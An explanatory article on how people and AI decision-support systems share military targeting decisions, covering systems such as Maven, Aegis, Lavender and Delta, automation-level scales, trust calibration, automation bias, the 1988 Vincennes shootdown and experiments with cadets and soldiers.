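# Human-machine co-decision in military settings: trust, responsibility and situational awareness

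## How people and machines share military decisions

Armed forces have used computers to help decide what to shoot at since the air-defence networks of the Cold War. Those early systems dealt with aircraft and missiles on radar. Newer software also searches satellite images and drone video for targets on the ground, proposes weapons to hit them and helps to assess the damage, while a person approves, supervises or can step in. The result is a co-decision, which means the outcome depends on both a machine's output and a person's judgement, whoever formally decides.

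### One target, from sensor to strike

American forces use the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, to look for targets such as mobile missile launchers. An expert quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) calls the system, which is built by the data company Palantir, "essentially an overlay", a layer that combines sensor data, satellite images and intelligence on troops. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the working steps in some detail.

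Commanders and analysts first decide where to point the sensors. Data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals then feeds into a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the images, and when one finds a match, such as a launcher, a yellow box appears around the object on an analyst's screen. According to Vision of Humanity, the models also attach a confidence score. The analyst checks the label, because an object marked as a launcher could be a decoy or a lorry carrying pipes.

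Once the launcher is a formal target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one and either authorises the strike or sends the file up for approval. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, that the software can then send the order by data link straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only confirms it by releasing the missile. Afterwards, new footage appears on the same screen, and people judge with the software's help whether the strike destroyed the launcher.

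The hardest judgement can come in the middle of this sequence. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine an analyst who learns that a target is about to move and asks for new options from the forces already on station. The only munition available has a larger blast radius. The software recalculates the expected harm to civilians, but people (the officer, the commander and a military lawyer) weigh that figure against the chance that the target escapes.

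### Advice, autonomy and the ground between

As a rough test, a decision is shared if changing the machine's output would change the outcome and replacing the person would sometimes change it too. An officer who reads a machine's list of proposed targets and rejects a third of them is sharing the decision. If every officer approves every entry, the machine is in effect making the decision. A concept note that the UK government published in May 2024 places such cases on a continuum from human-only to machine-only decisions. In the middle, people supply the context, goals and limits, while machines process data, find patterns and make recommendations. Peter Layton, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, argues that this interaction may matter more than who is in charge, and that designers can and must choose how much weight each side gets.

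Most of the software in the launcher example is for decision support. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions, and a person may accept or reject the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) applies much the same definition to the systems that Israel, Ukraine and the United States now use in war. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles until it picks up a radar signal and then dives on the source.

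Much policy depends on the distinction between weapons with some autonomy and software that only advises. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object to the underlying assumption that software that only advises leaves human judgement intact. In their view, its recommendations narrow the choice before the person considers it. Suppliers make the same distinction. CSIS reports that the AI company Anthropic, whose language model Claude was used in the targeting system Maven, refused in 2026 to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Those terms had not kept Claude out of Maven, and news reports describe the Pentagon using it there in the war with Iran.

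On a real network, decision support can be very close to an autonomous weapon. Palantir's UK defence lead told Rozouvan that a military can automate targeting as much as it wants, within legal bounds, while a human stays in the loop. In the most automated version, the only difference is that a person gives one approval on a phone or tablet.

### Four functions and ten levels

Engineers had a more detailed vocabulary for this long before Maven. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of any human-machine system into four functions, and a designer can automate each to a different degree.

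- **Information acquisition** is sensing and registering data. At a low degree the machine points the sensor. At a higher one it highlights some items, and at a higher one still it filters, so that the person sees only what got through.
- **Information analysis** is inference from the data. It runs from projecting an aircraft's track a minute ahead to merging many indicators into a single score.
- **Decision and action selection** is the choice among options.
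- **Action implementation** is carrying the choice out.

For the third function they used a ten-level scale, which Sheridan had first drawn up with William Verplank in 1978:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
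7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A system therefore has a profile of four settings instead of a single degree of autonomy. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each setting first by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, readiness to check the machine and ability to keep their skills. Designers would then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

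### What "in the loop" leaves out

Military debate mostly uses a cruder scale. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the action. On the ten-level scale, "in the loop" covers everything up to level 5. Level 6 is "on the loop", as is level 7 if the person can still stop the action. The remaining levels are "out of the loop".

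These terms describe only the location of the veto. They leave out the first two functions, which determine what the person knows when deciding whether to use it. For example, armed forces could truthfully describe two officers as in the loop even though their roles differ greatly. The first has watched an hour of drone video, found the launcher unaided and chosen the weapon, and the computer only transmits the order. The second sees a still image with a box around the target, a confidence score and a recommended weapon, and presses a button. An operator who is only on the loop, but has ten minutes and the raw sensor data, may well decide more than the second officer.

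Filtering raises a further difficulty, because people cannot approve a recommendation they never see. If software scans 10,000 vehicles and flags 50, the analyst makes decisions about only those 50. Without a filter, though, nobody would look at much of the imagery that drones and satellites collect. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

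The time people have to decide matters as much as the information they have. RUSI reports the claim that Israeli personnel often approved the recommendations of Lavender, a system that proposes people as targets, after about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept under their rules of engagement. If they are right, people made the main decision when they set that threshold in advance, and the officer who approved a given name may have had little left to add. The pilot who releases the missile in Palantir's example is in a similar position. Aircrews have long dropped bombs on coordinates that others gave them, so this position is not new, but it means that the last person in the chain can be the one who knows least about the target.

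### The main systems

Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence missile system, and Aegis is the combat system of American and several allied navies' warships. Both date from the 1980s and remain in service in late 2026. Their radar and software detect and track objects, classify them, rank the threats and work out an interception, so acquisition, analysis and implementation are highly automated. The crew sets the level of automation for the remaining function, the decision to fire. In one mode they approve each engagement (level 5), and in another the system fires unless they stop it (level 6). Changing modes therefore turns the same equipment from decision support into an autonomous weapon. An Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries shot down British and American aircraft in 2003.

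According to Defense One (2026), the core functions of the Maven Smart System are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing strike damage. Language models now let analysts question the data in ordinary words and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven therefore rates high in acquisition and analysis and around level 3 or 4 in choice, while its level in implementation depends on how a force connects it to its weapons. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people used it by September 2026, twice the January figure, and that a Pentagon official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

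The main argument for Maven is that it lets fewer people do the same work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS adds that the speed does not reduce analytical rigour or quality of judgement, but gives no measurements of either.

Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to produce targeting recommendations in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other sites, while Lavender rates individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Both automate much of the analysis and part of the target selection, but people approve the strikes and other systems carry them out. Israel has published little about how Gospel and Lavender work. In 2024 its military described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied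 that it was a list of people cleared for attack.

Ukraine's Delta is mainly a shared picture of the battlefield, with tools for planning operations and coordinating missions. An assistant added in August 2026 answers users' questions about how the software works, and Germany is to be the first foreign country with access to Delta, according to Militarnyi's *Germany First to Gain Access to Ukraine’s DELTA System* (2026). Soldiers also record results in Delta, and they entered more than 200,000 drone hits in June 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026). Delta's automation is thus strongest in acquiring and analysing information, while people make most of the decisions.

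Delta's target recognition comes from Avengers, a computer-vision platform that works inside its video module. Ukraine's defence ministry stated in 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams and detect an object in 2.2 seconds. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* still gave those figures in October 2026. An operator who watched only the flagged clips would therefore miss about 30% of the equipment. The 70% figure also doesn't measure how often Avengers flags something harmless, which an operator would need to know before deciding how closely to check its results.

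### The rules that every attack must meet

The law of armed conflict sets the same rules however people and machines divide the work. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to break either of the other two rules.

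Software can now inform each of these judgements by labelling the vehicle, estimating civilian harm and listing alternative weapons. Whether a person has made the judgement or only countersigned it depends on whether they rely on the machine neither too much nor too little, whether they still understand the situation well enough to notice when the machine is wrong, and who answers for the result. The position of the veto does not settle these questions.

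## Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, because people can rely on a machine without trusting it. An officer may approve a machine's recommendation because they believe it, have no time to check it, or are under orders to follow it, and an observer would see the same approval in each case.

### Trust and what people mistake for it

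Much of the research starts from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, which defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, notes that this vulnerability means misplaced trust has harmful consequences. Someone who can check every answer without effort or risk does not need to trust the source.

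Reliance is the observable act of following or depending on a system's output. Trustworthiness is how well the system does its job, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. People can rely on a system they distrust, most obviously when procedure requires it. In *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software procurement contributes to military accidents, the engineering psychologist John Hawley recalls an early interface for the Patriot air-defence system. His user tests found it so error-prone that, by his account, an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface, and soldiers had to use it "whether they like it or not".

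Trust can also exist without reliance. An analyst may think a detector is excellent but still wait for a second source because the rules of engagement require one.

The difference between trust and reliance matters when a force tries to stop officers approving recommendations too readily. If officers approve every recommendation because they have 20 seconds for each, a course that makes them more sceptical will change little. If they approve everything because they think the system is never wrong, they may not use extra time even if they are given it.

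### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is in the current conditions. An operator overtrusts a system if they expect it to be right nine times in ten when it is right only six times in ten, and distrusts it if those numbers are reversed.

Matching trust to a system's average reliability is rarely enough, because reliability changes with conditions. A model that finds launchers well in open desert may do badly in snow, or after the enemy starts using decoys. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows changes in the system's capability. They use "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, so that an operator can trust a system's tracking but doubt its labels.

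A system's reliability sometimes depends on a condition its crew cannot see. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it. To calibrate their trust, the crew would have needed to know that reliability depended on the hours since the last restart.

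### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is over-reliance on a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Mayer describes a study of commission errors in which pilots who received computer advice on de-icing did better than pilots without it when the advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong.

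A person can, however, follow wrong advice without being biased. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and nothing distinguishes the wrong case from the others, a sensible operator will follow the advice that time too. Calling this bias requires further evidence, such as that the person ignored contrary information or skipped a check they had time to make. The British Post Office scandal meets that standard. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because managers and prosecutors found it easier to believe that hundreds of people had stolen money than that the software was wrong.

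Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice even though the system is at least as reliable as the alternative. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compare research on automation bias, which shows that people are often overconfident in AI, with research on algorithm aversion, which shows that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Military decisions have high stakes and little time, so either overconfidence or caution is plausible in advance.

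Kahn and colleagues argue that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion. That seems right for a person's general attitude towards machines, but their behaviour can show both. An operator who rejects a fifth of all recommendations roughly at random will accept most of the wrong ones and reject many of the right ones.

### When overruling the machine helps

A simple model makes this exact. Suppose there are two possible answers, so that overruling wrong advice always gives the right one. The system is right with probability p. The operator overrules wrong advice at rate d and right advice at rate f. The pair is then right in two kinds of case: the system was right and the operator let it stand, or the system was wrong and the operator caught it. Joint accuracy is therefore

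p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

Without the operator, accuracy would be p. The operator adds (1 − p)d by catching a share d of the system's errors and subtracts pf by wrongly overruling a share f of its correct answers, so overruling improves accuracy only if d/f is greater than p/(1 − p). In the table, d is 60% and f is 5%, so d/f is 12.

| System's accuracy (p) | d/f needed to help | Joint accuracy with this operator |
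|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 88% |
| 90% | 9 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 93.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.7% |

An operator with the same skill raises the accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 99% of the time. The 99% system makes only ten errors in a thousand recommendations. The operator corrects six of these but wrongly overrides about 50 correct recommendations.

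It follows that a second opinion adds little by itself. If the operator ignores the advice and answers alone, with probability q of being right whether or not the machine is right, then d equals q, f equals 1 − q, and the formula reduces to q. The pair is then exactly as accurate as the person alone. A person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve on its results, but only by overruling it in the cases where it is likely to be wrong. That usually takes information the machine lacks, such as a patrol's report that an object the machine identified as a launcher is a lorry full of pipes.

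So far every error has counted the same, which is rarely true in war. When a system recommends a strike, an operator who follows wrong advice may kill civilians, and one who rejects right advice may let a launcher escape. If the first harm is W and the second is M, overruling reduces expected harm when d/f is greater than p/(1 − p) multiplied by M/W. If W is 20 times M, the threshold for a 99% accurate system falls from 99 to about 5, and the operator in the table becomes useful again. For a 90% accurate system it falls to 0.45. A threshold below 1 means that rejecting every recommendation would do less harm than accepting every one, so nobody should strike on that system's recommendation alone.

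Rejecting correct advice can also be the worse error. When a ship's system recommends firing at an incoming missile, wrongly overruling it may destroy the ship and kill everyone aboard. If that is ten times worse than a mistaken launch, the threshold for overruling a 90% accurate system rises from 9 to 90. How readily an operator should overrule the machine therefore depends on what it recommends and how often it is right.

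How often a detector is right depends partly on how common real targets are among the objects it examines. Suppose a detector flags 95% of real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of harmless objects (its specificity). If it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 (1%) are real targets, it will flag 95 of the targets and 495 of the 9,900 harmless vehicles. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct, while more than 99.9% of the vehicles it does not flag are harmless.

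Such a detector is still useful as a filter, because it cuts 10,000 vehicles to 590 and keeps nearly all the targets. But someone who hears "95% accurate" may wrongly think that a flagged vehicle has a 95% chance of being a target. If the force moves the same detector to an area where a fifth of the vehicles are targets, about 83% of its alarms will be correct. A well-calibrated operator should then believe its alarms far more readily, even though the software is unchanged.

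### How trust forms, falls and recovers

People tend to be wary of strangers and to trust them gradually. With machines, according to Mayer, they often start with something like faith and expect the system to work perfectly. An error then damages that trust badly, often leaving it lower than the system deserves. A sturdier trust, based on having seen how the system behaves, can replace the early faith.

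Mayer draws on a 2015 survey by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, which divides trust into three kinds. Dispositional trust comes from a person's culture, age and character. Situational trust depends on workload, risk, self-confidence and mood. Learned trust comes from a system's reputation and then from using it. Initial trust is not always high. Mayer also cites an Australian study in which service members were deeply sceptical of autonomous weapons.

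Several experiments show that people lose trust in automation after seeing it make mistakes. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. Participants initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions unless they learned why it might err, but that explanation also raised trust in unreliable aids. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, asked people to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

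Trust recovers more slowly than it falls. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch between automatic and manual control. Their trust dropped after faults and returned only gradually. Their choice also depended on how confident they were in running the plant by hand. All three experiments used volunteers who had little at stake, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its likely size in combat.

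Distrust can also persist because an operator who switches a system off after a bad error no longer sees it get things right, and so has no reason to switch it on again. Overtrust can persist too, since a fairly good system can go a long time without a visible mistake. A system that is right 95% of the time will give 20 correct answers in a row about 36% of the time, and an operator who has seen such a run may well think the system is perfect. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing the company's Autopilot in 2016 that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls.

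Consistent accuracy seems to make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. This is partly reasonable, because checking takes effort and finds errors less often when the system is good. But improving a system can therefore lower d, the rate at which people catch its remaining errors.

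All this learning needs feedback, which is often missing in war. A driver finds out about a missed exit within minutes, but an analyst may never learn whether a burnt-out vehicle was a launcher. Without that knowledge, experience makes the analyst more confident but no better calibrated.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers object to speaking of "trust" in machines at all. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) sets out the traditional view, on which trusting someone means believing in both their competence and their goodwill, and trust requires the possibility of betrayal. A missile-warning computer has no goodwill and cannot betray anyone, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a bridge. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further and argues that nobody needs to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that people remain accountable for its failures.

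Balis and O'Neill instead use "trust" in its everyday sense, to mean positive expectations about an AI's behaviour, with no assumption about its motives. They add that people often place trust in both the system and the organisation that supplies it.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people treat autonomous systems somewhat as handlers treat dogs. Drawing on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood distinguishes performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A system can earn performance trust without moral trust if it hits vehicles every time but takes no account of civilians nearby. Another system may strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are close. Wood adds that a regular unit in a major war might find a lethal drone trustworthy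 while peacekeepers would not, even though only the mission differs.

The performance sense of trust is enough for most problems in co-decision. An operator needs to know how often the system is right, and when, and Lee and See's definition covers that without reference to the machine's intentions. The objectors have a stronger case when something goes wrong, because soldiers who feel that the machine let them down may stop asking who tested it, who bought it and who decided to use it there. Goodwill and honesty matter in military AI, but at present they are mostly questions about those people.

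In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers define trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people agree with the AI.

In the accuracy model, operators can agree with a system equally often and still differ in how accurate their decisions are. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and three operators each accept 90% of its recommendations. The first rejects all the wrong ones and no others, so the final decision is always right. The second rejects recommendations at random, and the final decision is right 82% of the time. The third rejects only correct ones, and the figure falls to 80%. To tell these operators apart, a study has to record responses to right and wrong advice separately. It also helps to ask operators for their own answer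 before they see the advice, because someone who had already reached the same conclusion has agreed with the machine without relying on it.

Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration presupposes a known right answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI tool for advice at a fork in the trail. It correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter from a storm, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The advice was trustworthy, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. In military settings, someone could in principle check whether an object is a launcher, but there is no known right answer against which to score a machine on whether destroying it today serves the campaign, or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The criticism therefore weakens the case for calibration as a goal in systems that recommend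 courses of action, but not in those used for detection and identification. Benk and Sokol concede that judging decisions by their process is also hard, since few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Writers on automation have drawn opposite lessons from it. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They rely on earlier work by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who treat the case as an example of bias against automation. According to an article from the Stanley Center, however, Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter, and the crew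 trusted the system too much to challenge it.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) indicates that Aegis did not identify the aircraft, so the crew had no correct identification to reject or false one to believe. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team worked from the ship's data tapes as well as from testimony. The tapes show that Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing throughout and sending only a Mode III transponder code, which civilian aircraft use. But military aircraft can also send Mode III codes, and Iranian ones had done so, so the code could not establish what the aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

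The F-14 label came from an operator known as the identification supervisor, who queried the aircraft's transponder from a separate device at his console. He selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian flights, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device kept receiving signals from near the airfield instead of following the aircraft, and unusual atmospheric conditions there probably let it pick up a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor saw a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

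Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on the ship's large display. The screen now showed a human mistake among the system's own data, which may help explain why later writers blamed the machine. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the airline timetable. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the timetable crossed a time zone.

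The code may have been misread, but the altitude error looks more like a result of expectation. In the last minute before the launch, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced he was watching an attack, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought it possible that the coordinator had simply confused the figures for range and altitude, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

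The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking it. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," and that he knew those people to be reliable. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, observed that a quick look at the adviser's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain, Will Rogers, was busy with the gunboats and, as was his habit, left the readouts to operators with more training in them. When one officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

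The crew relied on each other and did not use the accurate data. In the terms above, they under-relied on the system without distrusting it. This was not algorithm aversion, because there is no record of anyone seeing the climb and disbelieving it. This reading is somewhat uncertain, since the investigators could not recover what Rogers and his senior officers had on their displays. The American military was also investigating itself, and it cleared everyone of culpable conduct. However, its findings on altitude and transponder codes count against the crew, and evidence from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, agrees with the tapes.

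Kahn and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if it is only that the machine's data was better than the crew's picture. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had used the system's information alone, he "might not have engaged". The reviewing officers disagreed about how much difference this would have made. Crist thought that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", closing on the ship and ignoring warnings, and Rogers would still have had less than five minutes to decide. The captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but his ship was about 18 miles away and not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

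*Machine Failing* traces the accident to design and procurement, which it argues set the crew up to fail. Details from the investigation partly support this reading. The large display that the senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, so they had to look down at a small readout or rely on what others called out. The user of the transponder device had to move its listening point by hand during the battle. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large display and find a way to make the device follow the selected aircraft.

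## Experiments on how soldiers and cadets use AI advice

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, which one accident cannot show because nobody can rerun it with different advice. Researchers can give some participants right advice and others wrong advice, or tell one group that the advice came from a computer and another that the same kind of advice came from a human analyst. Few such experiments have used military personnel, and their results seem to conflict at first. American cadets sometimes followed wrong advice from an AI. Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when an AI supplied the intelligence. Australian cadets made about the same decisions with or without labels from an AI.

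### Identifying aircraft

In the largest experiment, in 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, though in Russia and China they reached only city dwellers. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer.

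Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether the survey described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They then counted how often people switched their answer.

People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right only half the time, at random, so it contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds. If people rarely abandoned an answer that the advice had confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it contradicted them. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, little better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice, so much of this switching was not automation bias.

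People with a moderate background in AI switched their answers after AI advice more often than people with either less or more. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's experience of AI, their familiarity with it and their score on a two-question quiz into one index. With other factors held constant, the switching rate was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

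The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Switching includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a person who never switched would appear unbiased by this measure even if they ignored all the good advice. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly. AI background is also a poor predictor of what any one person will do, since the regression models that include it have a pseudo-R² of about 0.01, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

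Among people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a wrong answer with switches that made a right answer wrong. The share that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have judged better when to defer, although they may just have studied the pictures more carefully.

Self-confidence also affected how often people switched after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. People with above-average trust in AI switched more when the survey described the system as well tested, but the description made little difference to those with below-average trust. Publishing test results may therefore do little to win over operators who distrust AI in general.

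Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets from a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's academy. About 45% of those invited took part. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves.

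| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. For the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and background in and attitudes to AI. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets made only 20 such errors.

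The real gap between cadets and civilians may be wider, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were right more often. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as they were during practice, wrong advice misled cadets in about 10% of the cases where it could, and civilians in about 35%.

The results for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count aversion whenever a participant did not switch to correct advice. Because cadets and civilians had nearly equal rates, they suggest that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. But the count appears to include participants whose first answer was already correct and who therefore had no reason to switch. In the half of the rounds where the advice was correct, both groups did not switch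 about nine times in ten. If the cadets' first answers were 77% accurate, most of their 229 cases were agreement with the advice. Civilians were less accurate and would have agreed with correct advice less often, so more of their cases must have been refusals. The cadets may well have been better than the civilians at accepting correct advice too.

For the accuracy model in the previous section, the experiment gives a usable estimate of how often cadets overrule wrong advice, but not of how often they overrule right advice. It therefore cannot show whether a cadet and an AI together would do better than the AI alone. It also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise their answers only after receiving a recommendation.

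The reason the cadets did better is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI helped, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were also more likely to be male and to study science or engineering, and they knew more about AI. Yet in the regression, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who followed wrong advice, which counts against AI knowledge as the explanation.

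The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. But ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and by 2025 many civilians had also seen an AI make confident mistakes. A new civilian sample would help to separate the effect of the academy from changes over time.

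The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the young civilians hardly reacted to the description. Neither group treated AI and human advice very differently. Some of the behaviour counted as automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice, which also misled the crew of the Vincennes.

### Approving strikes

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system that armed forces use in targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants were to assess intelligence on targets from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether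 people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because they worried about the AI's limits and about accountability.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports on a study in which participants approved strikes more readily if human officers had supplied the intelligence than if an AI had, particularly when the strike was likely to cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky does not give the size of this difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

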